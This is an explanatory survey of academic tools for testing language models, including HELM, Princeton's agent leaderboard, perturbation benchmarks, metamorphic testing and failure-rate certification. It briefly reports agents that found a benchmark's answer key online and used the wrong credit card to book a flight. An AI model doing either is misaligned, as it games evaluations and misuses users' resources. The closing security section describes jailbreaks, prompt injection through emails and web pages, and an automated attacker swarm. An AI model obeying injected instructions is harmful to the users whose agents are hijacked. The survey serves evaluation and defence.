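# University-built tools for testing the robustness, security and reliability of large language models

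## How a language model is tested and what universities build

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Companies build these models into coding assistants, search tools and customer-service software, and anyone who buys, sells or regulates such a product needs to know how often it fails. University groups have written much of the public software for measuring this. In their work, robustness is how well a system maintains its stated performance under changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as a typing error in a question. Security is how well a system resists someone who chooses inputs to make it fail. A reliable system performs its required function consistently under stated conditions, and its users can anticipate its failures.

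The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a conformity assessment for uses of artificial intelligence that it classes as high-risk. In this procedure, the provider must show that a product meets the legal requirements that apply to it. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act requires evaluation but does not specify the metrics or methods. Providers and assessors therefore look to existing tools that produce numerical results.

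### One test item, from prompt to score

A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use as an example an anatomy question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It asks for the word for the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The item consists of an input (the question) and a list of references: anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. Homeostasis is labelled "correct".

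A template turns the item into a prompt. Testers can put all four options into one prompt, lettered A to D, and ask for a letter, or they can write four prompts, each with one option, and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Many templates also open with a few solved questions, a practice known as few-shot prompting. These choices can affect the score more than the ability being tested does. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when each option had its own prompt and no solved examples came first, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all options shared one prompt after five solved examples. Developers train chat models on text with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and El Filali and Bedar warn that such a model may fail dramatically on a test that leaves the markers out.

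Next come the sampling settings. For every possible next token $i$ the model computes a raw score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose the raw score for the letter D is one unit higher than the score for B, and every other token has a negligible probability. The model answers D 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$, and this share approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. In the anatomy example, the temperature is zero and the answer is limited to one token, so a model that has learned the term outputs only the letter D.

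Scoring then means comparing one letter with another. This exact matching takes little work, but it gets harder once models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) use a regular expression, which is a text-matching pattern, to find the chosen option in the output. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the official pattern missed answers that models set in bold, wrapped in mathematical markup or followed with a stray number. The researchers had to widen the pattern so that correct answers would not be counted as wrong.

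For other tasks, a script can check the answer. In one item from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the model must write a summary of at least 300 words with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A script can check these requirements without interpreting the content. Coding benchmarks are also scored automatically, by running the model's program against tests.

Where neither method will do, researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. For open conversation, Xu and colleagues had three judge models mark each answer from 1 to 10 against a checklist, averaged the marks and rescaled them with $(s-1)/9$, so that a 7 becomes 0.67. For olympiad-style mathematics, the three judges voted on whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. The reason for using three is practical. A judge may favour models that resemble it, and now and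 then one returns a verdict in a format that the software cannot read. The official judging prompt for the mathematics benchmark had a worse defect, since it encouraged judges to hallucinate when a wrong answer ran long, and the team replaced it. (Errors of judge models return under the validity of benchmark scores.)

The last step is to average the scores across a benchmark's items. Xu and colleagues cap each benchmark at 1,000 items. With accuracy near 70%, the standard error of an average over 1,000 items is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead on a single benchmark of that size is weak evidence that one model is better.

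A test harness is the software that sends the tasks to a model under set conditions, then records and scores the answers. Different harnesses can give very different scores for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They obtained a score of 0.553 and list three other published scores of 0.514, 0.581 and 0.716. Part of the gap may come from the model itself, because Xu and colleagues ran a version that the hosting company had compressed.

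### Two runs, and three things a score can describe

At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs can differ by design. They can also differ at temperature zero, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions therefore affects the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair the machine adds first. A provider's server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from a different text. The model itself can also change between runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some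 providers swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that resellers could serve differently compressed versions under one name.

The word "model" refers only to the trained network. A system is the product that a company builds around it, with instructions, filters, data and an interface. An agent is a system that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its scaffold is the prompts, tools and control logic that let the model do this. Testing a model and testing a system can give very different results. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce the results of published computational research. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the best result with the benchmark's own scaffold is 51.1%, by Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with a different scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and 95.5% after the researchers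 corrected grading errors by hand. Its earlier leaderboard result, with the benchmark's own scaffold, was much lower. The Princeton team declared the benchmark solved in December 2025, about a week after publishing that lower result. The high-risk rules of the EU AI Act apply to systems, and a score for a model alone does not show how the system will behave.

### Six kinds of tool

What academic groups build falls roughly into six kinds, though a large project may span several.

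- Harnesses run the tests. Stanford's HELM framework is a Python package that anyone can install with one command.
- Single-property benchmarks measure one thing. CORE-Bench, which came out of Princeton, is about reproducing research and nothing else.
- Multi-property suites package several benchmarks so that a model receives a profile of scores; TrustLLM does this for the properties that its makers group under trustworthiness.
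- Automatic generators produce new test cases by program, so that testers do not depend on a fixed list that developers may have seen. GRIEF, which comes up under security, is an example.
- Some tools map tests to legal duties, as COMPL-AI does for the EU AI Act.
- Written assessment procedures are documents for people to work through. In 2022 a group around Oxford published capAI, which takes a company through the stages of an AI system's life with the Act in view.

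The maintainers are mostly research centres whose staff and students also write the papers. They release their tools as open code and as leaderboards (public tables that rank models by score), and sometimes through a company. LatticeFlow AI, a spin-off of ETH Zurich, helped to build COMPL-AI, and Chatbot Arena, a ranking by public vote that began at Berkeley, became a business in 2025. Funding comes from universities, foundations and, in part, the companies whose models are tested. OpenAI and Google gave Princeton free use of their models for its agent leaderboard. Google also helped to fund HELM, as Bommasani, Liang and Lee acknowledge in *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022). Such support does not necessarily bias the results, but an assessor who wants independent evidence would want to know about it.

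### HELM

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022, after a team of 50 had worked on it for a year. At the time, it was nearly impossible to compare models. On average, a model had public results on 17.9% of the tests that became HELM's core, and the original papers on two prominent models, Google's T5 and an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, had no test datasets in common.

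HELM evaluates language models on a grid of scenarios and metrics. A scenario is a use of a model, which the designers specify by task, domain and language. Earlier benchmarks usually measured accuracy on one dataset and, say, toxicity on another. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure every metric on every scenario, so that readers could see when a model did better on one metric but worse on another. They measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of 16 core scenarios with seven metrics.

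The seven metrics were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its observed success rate. To measure robustness, the harness alters each input in several ways, such as adding typos, and counts only the worst result. The fairness metric works the same way, with changes such as a switch of dialect. Bias and toxicity concern what a model writes, and efficiency concerns how much computing it uses. Another 26 scenarios, outside the grid, covered particular skills and risks such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of protected text.

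The models in the first run are now outdated. The run covered 30 models from 12 organisations, including OpenAI's GPT-3 family, BLOOM and OPT, and raised the average share of core scenarios each model was tested on to 96%. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. Accuracy and robustness rose together across models, but some individual results show drops that accuracy scores alone would not reveal. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the harness altered the inputs.

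HELM's full grid of scenarios and metrics was demanding to run. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) covered only capabilities and used one random choice of solved examples instead of the original three, which made individual results more variable. Safety moved to a separate leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025, testing 22 models on five scenarios covering general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. Each scenario has a single metric, and none measures robustness or calibration. HELM's main capability ranking therefore no longer crosses scenarios with metrics, the design that later projects adopted from HELM.

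Xu and colleagues also changed the ranking rule. The original HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the scenarios. Suppose model A scores 0.90 and 0.50 on two scenarios, and model B scores 0.89 and 0.70. Each wins once, so they tie, although B is nearly level on the first scenario and far ahead on the second. Adding or removing a third model also shifts the win rates. They therefore rank models by mean score, which would put B at 0.795 and A at 0.70. On their first table, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, a gap too small to settle which was better.

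Stanford CRFM lists three flagship HELM leaderboards: Capabilities, Safety and one for models that also process images. Others cover medicine, finance, individual languages and compliance with regulation, and all of them publish the prompts and answers behind each score. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on the leaderboards. Volunteers still repair the code and accept additions of notable models to it, so a company can test a current model with HELM, but it will have to run the tests itself and vouch for the set-up.

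### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) extends the idea to agents with a three-dimensional grid of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. An agent may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task and needs a working environment to act in, so HAL's harness distributes the runs over hundreds of virtual machines and logs every model call and its cost. In the ICLR version of their paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report surveying 30 agent benchmarks and choosing nine, which cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They tested nine models on these benchmarks in 21,730 runs, costing about $40,000 in total.

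HAL plots agents' accuracy against their cost and marks those that no cheaper agent beats, because agents with similar accuracy can differ widely in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in one scaffold reached 42.3% accuracy for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another reached 40.0% for $1,577. A higher setting for reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in accuracy in most runs, which is stronger than the count supports, because the 21 include ties.

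HAL's most useful contribution to the study of reliability is probably its analysis of agent logs. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for set kinds of behaviour and checked a sample by hand. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, an agent had found the answer key online. Other agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Ordinary scoring doesn't separate harmful failures from harmless ones, since an agent that leaks a customer's card details receives the same zero as one that declines to answer. The team also found faults in the tests through the logs. A scaffold in the official code of TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included actual test items among its solved examples, so the team discarded the results it had already paid to produce with that scaffold.

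HAL has also stopped adding new models. According to an undated notice on its site, this is because the group is now working on measures of reliability. The newest models among its top results date from late 2025.

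## Robustness when the input changes

A benchmark usually puts each question to a model in one wording, but users misspell words, paste in stray line breaks and phrase the same question in different ways. HELM's main capability ranking no longer measures how much these variations reduce performance, so the evidence now comes from more specialised tools. Their designers disagree about what counts as robustness, which affects the scores.

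### Robustness of what, and to what

Calling a system robust doesn't specify which performance has to stay stable or which changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" in *Lost in Vagueness*. A statement that specifies both might be that the share of insurance claims a system sorts correctly falls by no more than two percentage points when one word in twenty contains a typing error. The two-point limit is a tolerance, which should be tighter where failures do more harm, and the fall is measured against the system's performance on text without typing errors.

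Whether a system counts as robust depends on which measure of performance is chosen. For a video filter that protects children, precision is the share of videos let through that are harmless, and recall is the share of all harmless videos that get through. Tamponi and colleagues would put precision first for such a filter, because losing some good videos matters less than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to detect thieves may put recall first and accept false alarms. If blurred footage halves a system's recall but leaves its precision unchanged, the system is robust for the filter's purpose but not for the shop's.

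The input changes worth testing depend on the model's use, data and type. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies in which researchers trained the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. One team looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested its network against six methods of deliberate manipulation. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested its network on American X-rays. Both teams used the same performance measure, but neither team's test would have suited the other's purpose.

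This affects the European standards that will spell out the AI Act's robustness requirement in technical terms. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has asked for a small number of requirements that apply to every kind of AI system, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be both that broad and that clear. They propose that general standards set principles and vocabulary, while domain-specific standards list the perturbations that matter in each field, with a shared repository of tests that providers can add to. Without such lists, a provider chooses its own perturbations and may choose ones that its system passes. The argument is convincing on this point, but it is less clear who would keep the lists current, and the proposal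 is a framework that does not include a finished standard for any field.

Accuracy is how often a system is right, and robustness is how much of that accuracy remains when the input changes. A system generalises if it does well on new items, such as exam questions that nobody has used before. A robustness test in the narrow sense alters existing items instead, so each answer can be compared with the answer to the original. Tamponi and colleagues use the word more widely and include the move from Chinese to American X-rays, although no American image is an altered copy of a Chinese one. Robustness and security differ in who makes the change. A user may type "captial" by accident, while an attacker may type it to get past a filter and will keep trying other spellings until one works.

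### The accuracy ratio and the flip rate

The simplest measure divides accuracy on the altered inputs by accuracy on the originals:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose typing errors lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and model B's from 60% to 57%. A keeps 72/90 = 0.80 of its accuracy and B keeps 57/60 = 0.95. B is more robust, but A still answers more of the misspelt questions correctly.

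On multiple-choice tests, the ratio also favours weak models. With four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so A's ratio could fall to 0.28 before A did worse than guessing, while B's could fall only to 0.42. The ratio is of little use without the two accuracies used to calculate it.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and after a rewording it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 others right. Its accuracy is still 80% and its ratio is 1, but a fifth of its answers have changed. The flip rate counts them:

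$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $x_i'$ is the altered question. The term in the sum is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports flips in both directions for two open models with 7 billion parameters each, whose accuracy on reworded science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives flip rates on three sets of medical and public-health questions. Under one kind of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 percentage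 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 nano lost 8. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often from one wrong answer to another. These figures alone would fit equally well if more of Qwen's flips had corrected errors. Separate counts of flips from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from wrong to wrong would show which explanation is right.

In the same work, Mistral-7B's flip rate ranged from 15% to 38% depending on the task, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed between 5% and 11%. A health service that saw only Mistral's average across tasks would know little about how the model would do on the service's own questions.

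Two runs of the same prompt can produce different answers, so rewording does not cause every change. A tester therefore also needs to repeat the unaltered prompt and count how many answers change.

### Typing errors and synonyms

Early tools searched for the most damaging change rather than a typical one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the benchmark AdvGLUE at the University of Illinois, Zhejiang University and Microsoft. They started from GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, and applied 14 methods of attack. A typing-error example came about in these steps:

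1. A program identifies the words in a sentence that matter most to a model's answer.
2. It replaces them with misspellings, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish".
3. The researchers keep the altered sentence only if it misleads that model and two others.
4. They drop it if more than 15% of its words have changed.
5. Five people label the sentence, and it stays in the benchmark if at least four agree and their label matches the original one.

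For synonyms, only the second step differs. The program looks for replacements whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, are close to the original word's.

ELECTRA, a leading model at the time, scored 93.2 on GLUE but 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best performer on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These models predate chat assistants and their scores are now only of historical interest, but the benchmark's design still affects how to interpret an AdvGLUE score. Because the third step keeps only sentences that misled all three models, the test is close to a worst case, and the scores do not measure how often ordinary typing errors cause mistakes.

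Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, moved the perturbation from the item to the instruction. An instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive" may precede hundreds of reviews, so an error in it can affect every answer. For an instruction $P$ and items $x$ with correct answers $y$, the search looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most harm in total:

$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

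$L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $C$ is the set of changes the tester allows. The team used misspellings, synonyms, irrelevant endings (a string of random characters, or the phrase "and true is true") and instructions translated into English from six other languages. The team produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets.

Zhu and colleagues report a performance drop rate, $1 - R$. On average, synonyms lowered the models' performance by up to 33%, misspellings by about 20% and irrelevant endings by about 12%. (Their introduction gives 39% for synonyms, which does not match their results.) Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average loss from about a third to about a fifth. GPT-4 lost 8% and ChatGPT 18%, but the comparison favours GPT-4. Because a search against GPT-4 would have cost too much, the team tested it only with prompts optimised against ChatGPT,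 and such prompts lose much of their effect on other models.

The stated aim was to imitate users' slips. Searching for the most harmful slip is an odd way to do this, because ordinary users have no reason to misspell exactly the word on which the answer depends. These results for 2023 models are from a stress test and should not be used to predict how the models perform in everyday use.

### Prompt formats and behavioural checklists

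A prompt's layout can change while its words stay the same. One format might put "Question:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, and another "QUESTION -" and "ANSWER -" on the same line. FormatSpread, a University of Washington tool by Sclar and colleagues, runs a task in many such formats and reports the gap between the best and worst accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that capital letters, spaces and separators can make a significant difference.

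Suppose a model scores 71%, 74%, 78%, 79% and 83% in five equivalent formats. The spread between the best and worst scores is 12 points, and a company that publishes only the 83% has picked the most favourable format, perhaps without knowing it. The spread tends to grow as testers try more formats, so two spreads are comparable only when the testers tried the same number.

With CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, testers start from a list of what a system must be able to do, such as handle negation or the order of events, instead of from existing test items. They then write templates from which a program generates many cases. Wang and colleagues included some of these cases in AdvGLUE. In one, a text states that Tony and Marilyn were both executives and that Marilyn is now an assistant, and the model must decide whether the text answers the question "What is Tony's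 profession?" BERT got 16% of the CheckList cases right and T5 got 69%, although their average GLUE scores were close, at 86 and 90.

A list of abilities helps a developer find the fault, because a cluster of failures on negation is more informative than a lower average score. But many templates create new items instead of altered copies, so a low score on them may mean that a model lacks the ability altogether rather than loses it when the wording changes.

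### Testing without a correct answer

Benchmarks of this kind need inputs labelled with the right answers, but most real inputs are unlabelled. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing outputs with each other. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model labels a text as positive or negative. If the label changes but the meaning does not, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester can detect the error without knowing which.

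A metamorphic relation is an implication from inputs to outputs:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

For example, $\mathcal{R}_i$ might be "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ might be "the two outputs are the same". Other relations require the output to change. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse the model's verdict on it, and adding praise to a review should make the model rate it as more positive.

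Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers. They built 36 of these into an open-source tool, which *LLMORPH* (2026) describes, and ran 561,267 tests on three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation, compared with 14% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a short text left open whether a statement was true, but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the statement followed from the text.

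The test items happened to have labels, so Cho and colleagues could check what the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake twice. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, a fault that checking the original answer against its label would not have exposed. Consistency is a weaker requirement than correctness, since a system that gives the same answer to every input would pass every test that requires equal outputs.

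The team also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and the researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern. An assessor might be more concerned, because only 28% failed every time. The team did not rerun the tests that passed at first, some of which would presumably have failed on a repeat.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

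Cho and colleagues examined 967 of the reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms arose because a program changed the text too much or too little. For example, it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which many people would not understand either. If the same share applied throughout, the failure rate of 18% would fall to about 11%. That estimate is rough because the team sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations rather than in proportion to the number of failures.

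Whether a substitution is harmless depends on the task. "The tallest building" and "the highest building" ask for the same fact, but a reviewer who calls a film "superb" may be more enthusiastic than one who calls it "great", and a higher sentiment score would then be correct. Changing a small word can matter more. A model is right to answer a question differently when "the nurse may give a second dose" becomes "the nurse should give a second dose". A tester who treats the two sentences as equivalent would penalize that model and reward one that ignored the difference.

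Human checks reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that around 90% of the examples from existing attack methods either changed the meaning or misled people as well, but their own breakdown does not support a figure that high. They discarded 60–80% of the examples for failing to mislead all three models or changing too many words. Of the rest, they discarded 30–40% because the annotators could not agree and another 20–30% because the label had changed. That share is still large enough to be a reason to distrust any robustness score based on automatic paraphrases without a human check.

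Romanou and colleagues use a narrower criterion, under which a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information. However, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and helped human annotators judge them, so it may have missed its own errors. The criterion also suits multiple-choice questions better than free text, because a change in meaning that would matter in a letter or a medical note can leave the correct option unchanged.

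Researchers are trying to automate checks on the meaning of altered inputs. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines whether such checks make metamorphic tests more valid. However, a strict check may accept only paraphrases so mild that they test very little.

### Results on recent models

Brittlebench, from Meta with EPFL in Lausanne and Northeastern University, covers the widest range of perturbations on fairly recent models. Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: they changed words (typing errors, split words, extra spaces), padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrased the question. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell from the original wording to the worst result in each of these four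 groups, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

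These are the worst results, so a typical typing error lowers performance less. Character-level errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU by about 2%. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so its row probably understates its ability. Both commercial models date from 2025, and the drops may differ for their successors.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts every change of order, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores. It still shows that a narrow lead on a leaderboard may depend on the wording of the prompts.

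Romanou and colleagues also compute a brittleness score. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of its variants that the model answers correctly. The total variance of right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$V = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{questions differ in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}_{\text{variants of one question differ}}$$

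The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can score 0.5 even if few of its answers change. For example, a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every variant, and the last one correctly in half of its variants, is right 99.5% of the time. Its brittleness score is still 0.5 because the last question accounts for nearly all of its variance. The researchers similarly attribute high brittleness scores on MMLU and GPQA to how much of the remaining difficulty the models have already mastered. They also ran each prompt only once, so the second part includes any random variation between runs.

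Asking a model to reason step by step can raise its accuracy without making it much more robust. For Claude Opus 4.5, it raised accuracy but reduced the drop under word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger drop for an older model, GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, written-out reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90%, but typing errors then lowered it to 70%. The test used only 100 problems, so each of these percentages could be several points off.

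Larger models are often more robust, but not always. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that consistency across paraphrases typically rises with the number of parameters, although gaps remain, and that training on paraphrases can bring small models close to larger ones. In the table above, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 does worse on average than the version half its size. *LANTERN* (2026) finds that Microsoft's Phi-4 did poorly despite its 14 billion parameters. It also finds that models trained to follow instructions hold up better than base models, which lack that training. Part of the evidence for this is that instruction-trained models are more accurate on altered inputs, but higher accuracy on the unaltered inputs could fully explain that result.

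*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) compared seven models under random changes of wording. GPT-5 nano lost 6.9% of its baseline accuracy and a Gemini model 22.3%, which are ratios of 0.93 and 0.78. Being polite to the models did not improve the accuracy of most of them. (Princeton's results for agents that receive reworded instructions belong with reliability.)

### Certifying a failure rate

Statistical certification draws test prompts from a probability distribution instead of using a fixed list of altered prompts. In practice, the distribution is a recipe that a program follows to generate as many prompts as the tester wants. The tester draws a sample, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the system fails on a new prompt from the same recipe.

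*Lumos* (2025), a work on certifying language-model systems, includes a program that generates multiple-choice questions about medicines. The program picks a random drug from PrimeKG, a database of medical knowledge, then picks one disease that the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. It inserts the two diseases into the question "Which drug treats … and is contraindicated for …?", adds background text and three wrong drugs, and shuffles the four options. Because the program makes every choice explicit, it defines exactly which input changes the robustness test covers.

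The simplest calculation applies when nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ independent prompts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and $n = 300$, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller still. A tester who sees no failure in 300 prompts can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. If there are $k$ failures, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$:

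$$p \leq \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

If a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 5% plus 3.9%, or 8.9%. Other formulas give tighter limits from the same data.

A limit of this kind is more informative than a benchmark average because it specifies a confidence level and the population of prompts it applies to. It is weaker than a formal proof, which covers every input within its assumptions. Tamponi and colleagues note that such proofs exist for neural networks but rest on restrictive assumptions.

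The limit applies only to prompts generated by the recipe. A system certified on the medicines example might still fail when a patient describes symptoms without naming a disease, when the question contains typing errors, or when the drug is missing from the database. The proportions within the recipe also matter. Suppose 1% of the generated prompts concern one rare disease, and the system fails on all of them and on nothing else. A certified failure rate of at most 1% would be correct, but a clinic for that disease would see only failures. The limit also does not cover attacks, because an attacker does not draw prompts at random from the recipe.

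## Security against an attacker

An attacker looks for prompts that make a system fail and sends only those. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a forbidden request, and a system wrongly grants it for 10 of them. The system fails on 0.1% of randomly chosen wordings, but an attacker who has found one of the 10 succeeds every time.

A test with random changes estimates an average, while an attacker is after a maximum:

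$$\bar{p} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in C}\, p(x) \qquad\qquad p^{*} = \max_{x \in C}\, p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ makes the system fail, and $C$ is the set of inputs the attacker can use. In the example, the average failure probability is 0.1%, but the maximum is 100%. A low average failure rate under random changes therefore gives no useful bound on the failure rate when an attacker chooses the changes.

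### Threat models

The set $C$ depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, how many attempts they have, and what counts as success.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an outsider, who puts instructions into an email or a web page that the user's agent reads while working and then carries out. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal way to separate them.

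*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes attackers by their level of access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change to the prompt would affect the output. At the other two levels, an attacker can only send prompts and see either the probabilities of the possible outputs or just the finished text. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it. Keeping a model closed gives only partial protection, because an attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

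Every benchmark limits what the attacker can do. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) does not let attackers rewrite the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or supply the opening words of the model's answer. Its scores therefore do not measure the security of a product that lets users do either.

A testable security claim might be that a customer who can send a bank's chatbot 100 messages and see only its written answers has less than a 1% chance of obtaining another customer's balance.

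### One attempt and a hundred attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result under a stated threat model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 2\%$, the probability that at least one of $k = 100$ attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. It first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt. To keep the probability over 100 attempts to 5%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 2,000.

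Real attempts are rarely independent. A 2% success rate might mean that 2 forbidden requests in 100 always get through and the other 98 never do, in which case repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. A benchmark that runs each prompt once at temperature zero cannot distinguish this case from the independent attempts the formula assumes.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, so the formula understates the defender's risk. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an automated swarm of attackers that targeted GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over 15 rounds. Its success rate rose from 33% in the first two rounds to 73% in the last. The 225 attacks averaged about 15 per round, so the final figure is rough, but the rate roughly doubled.

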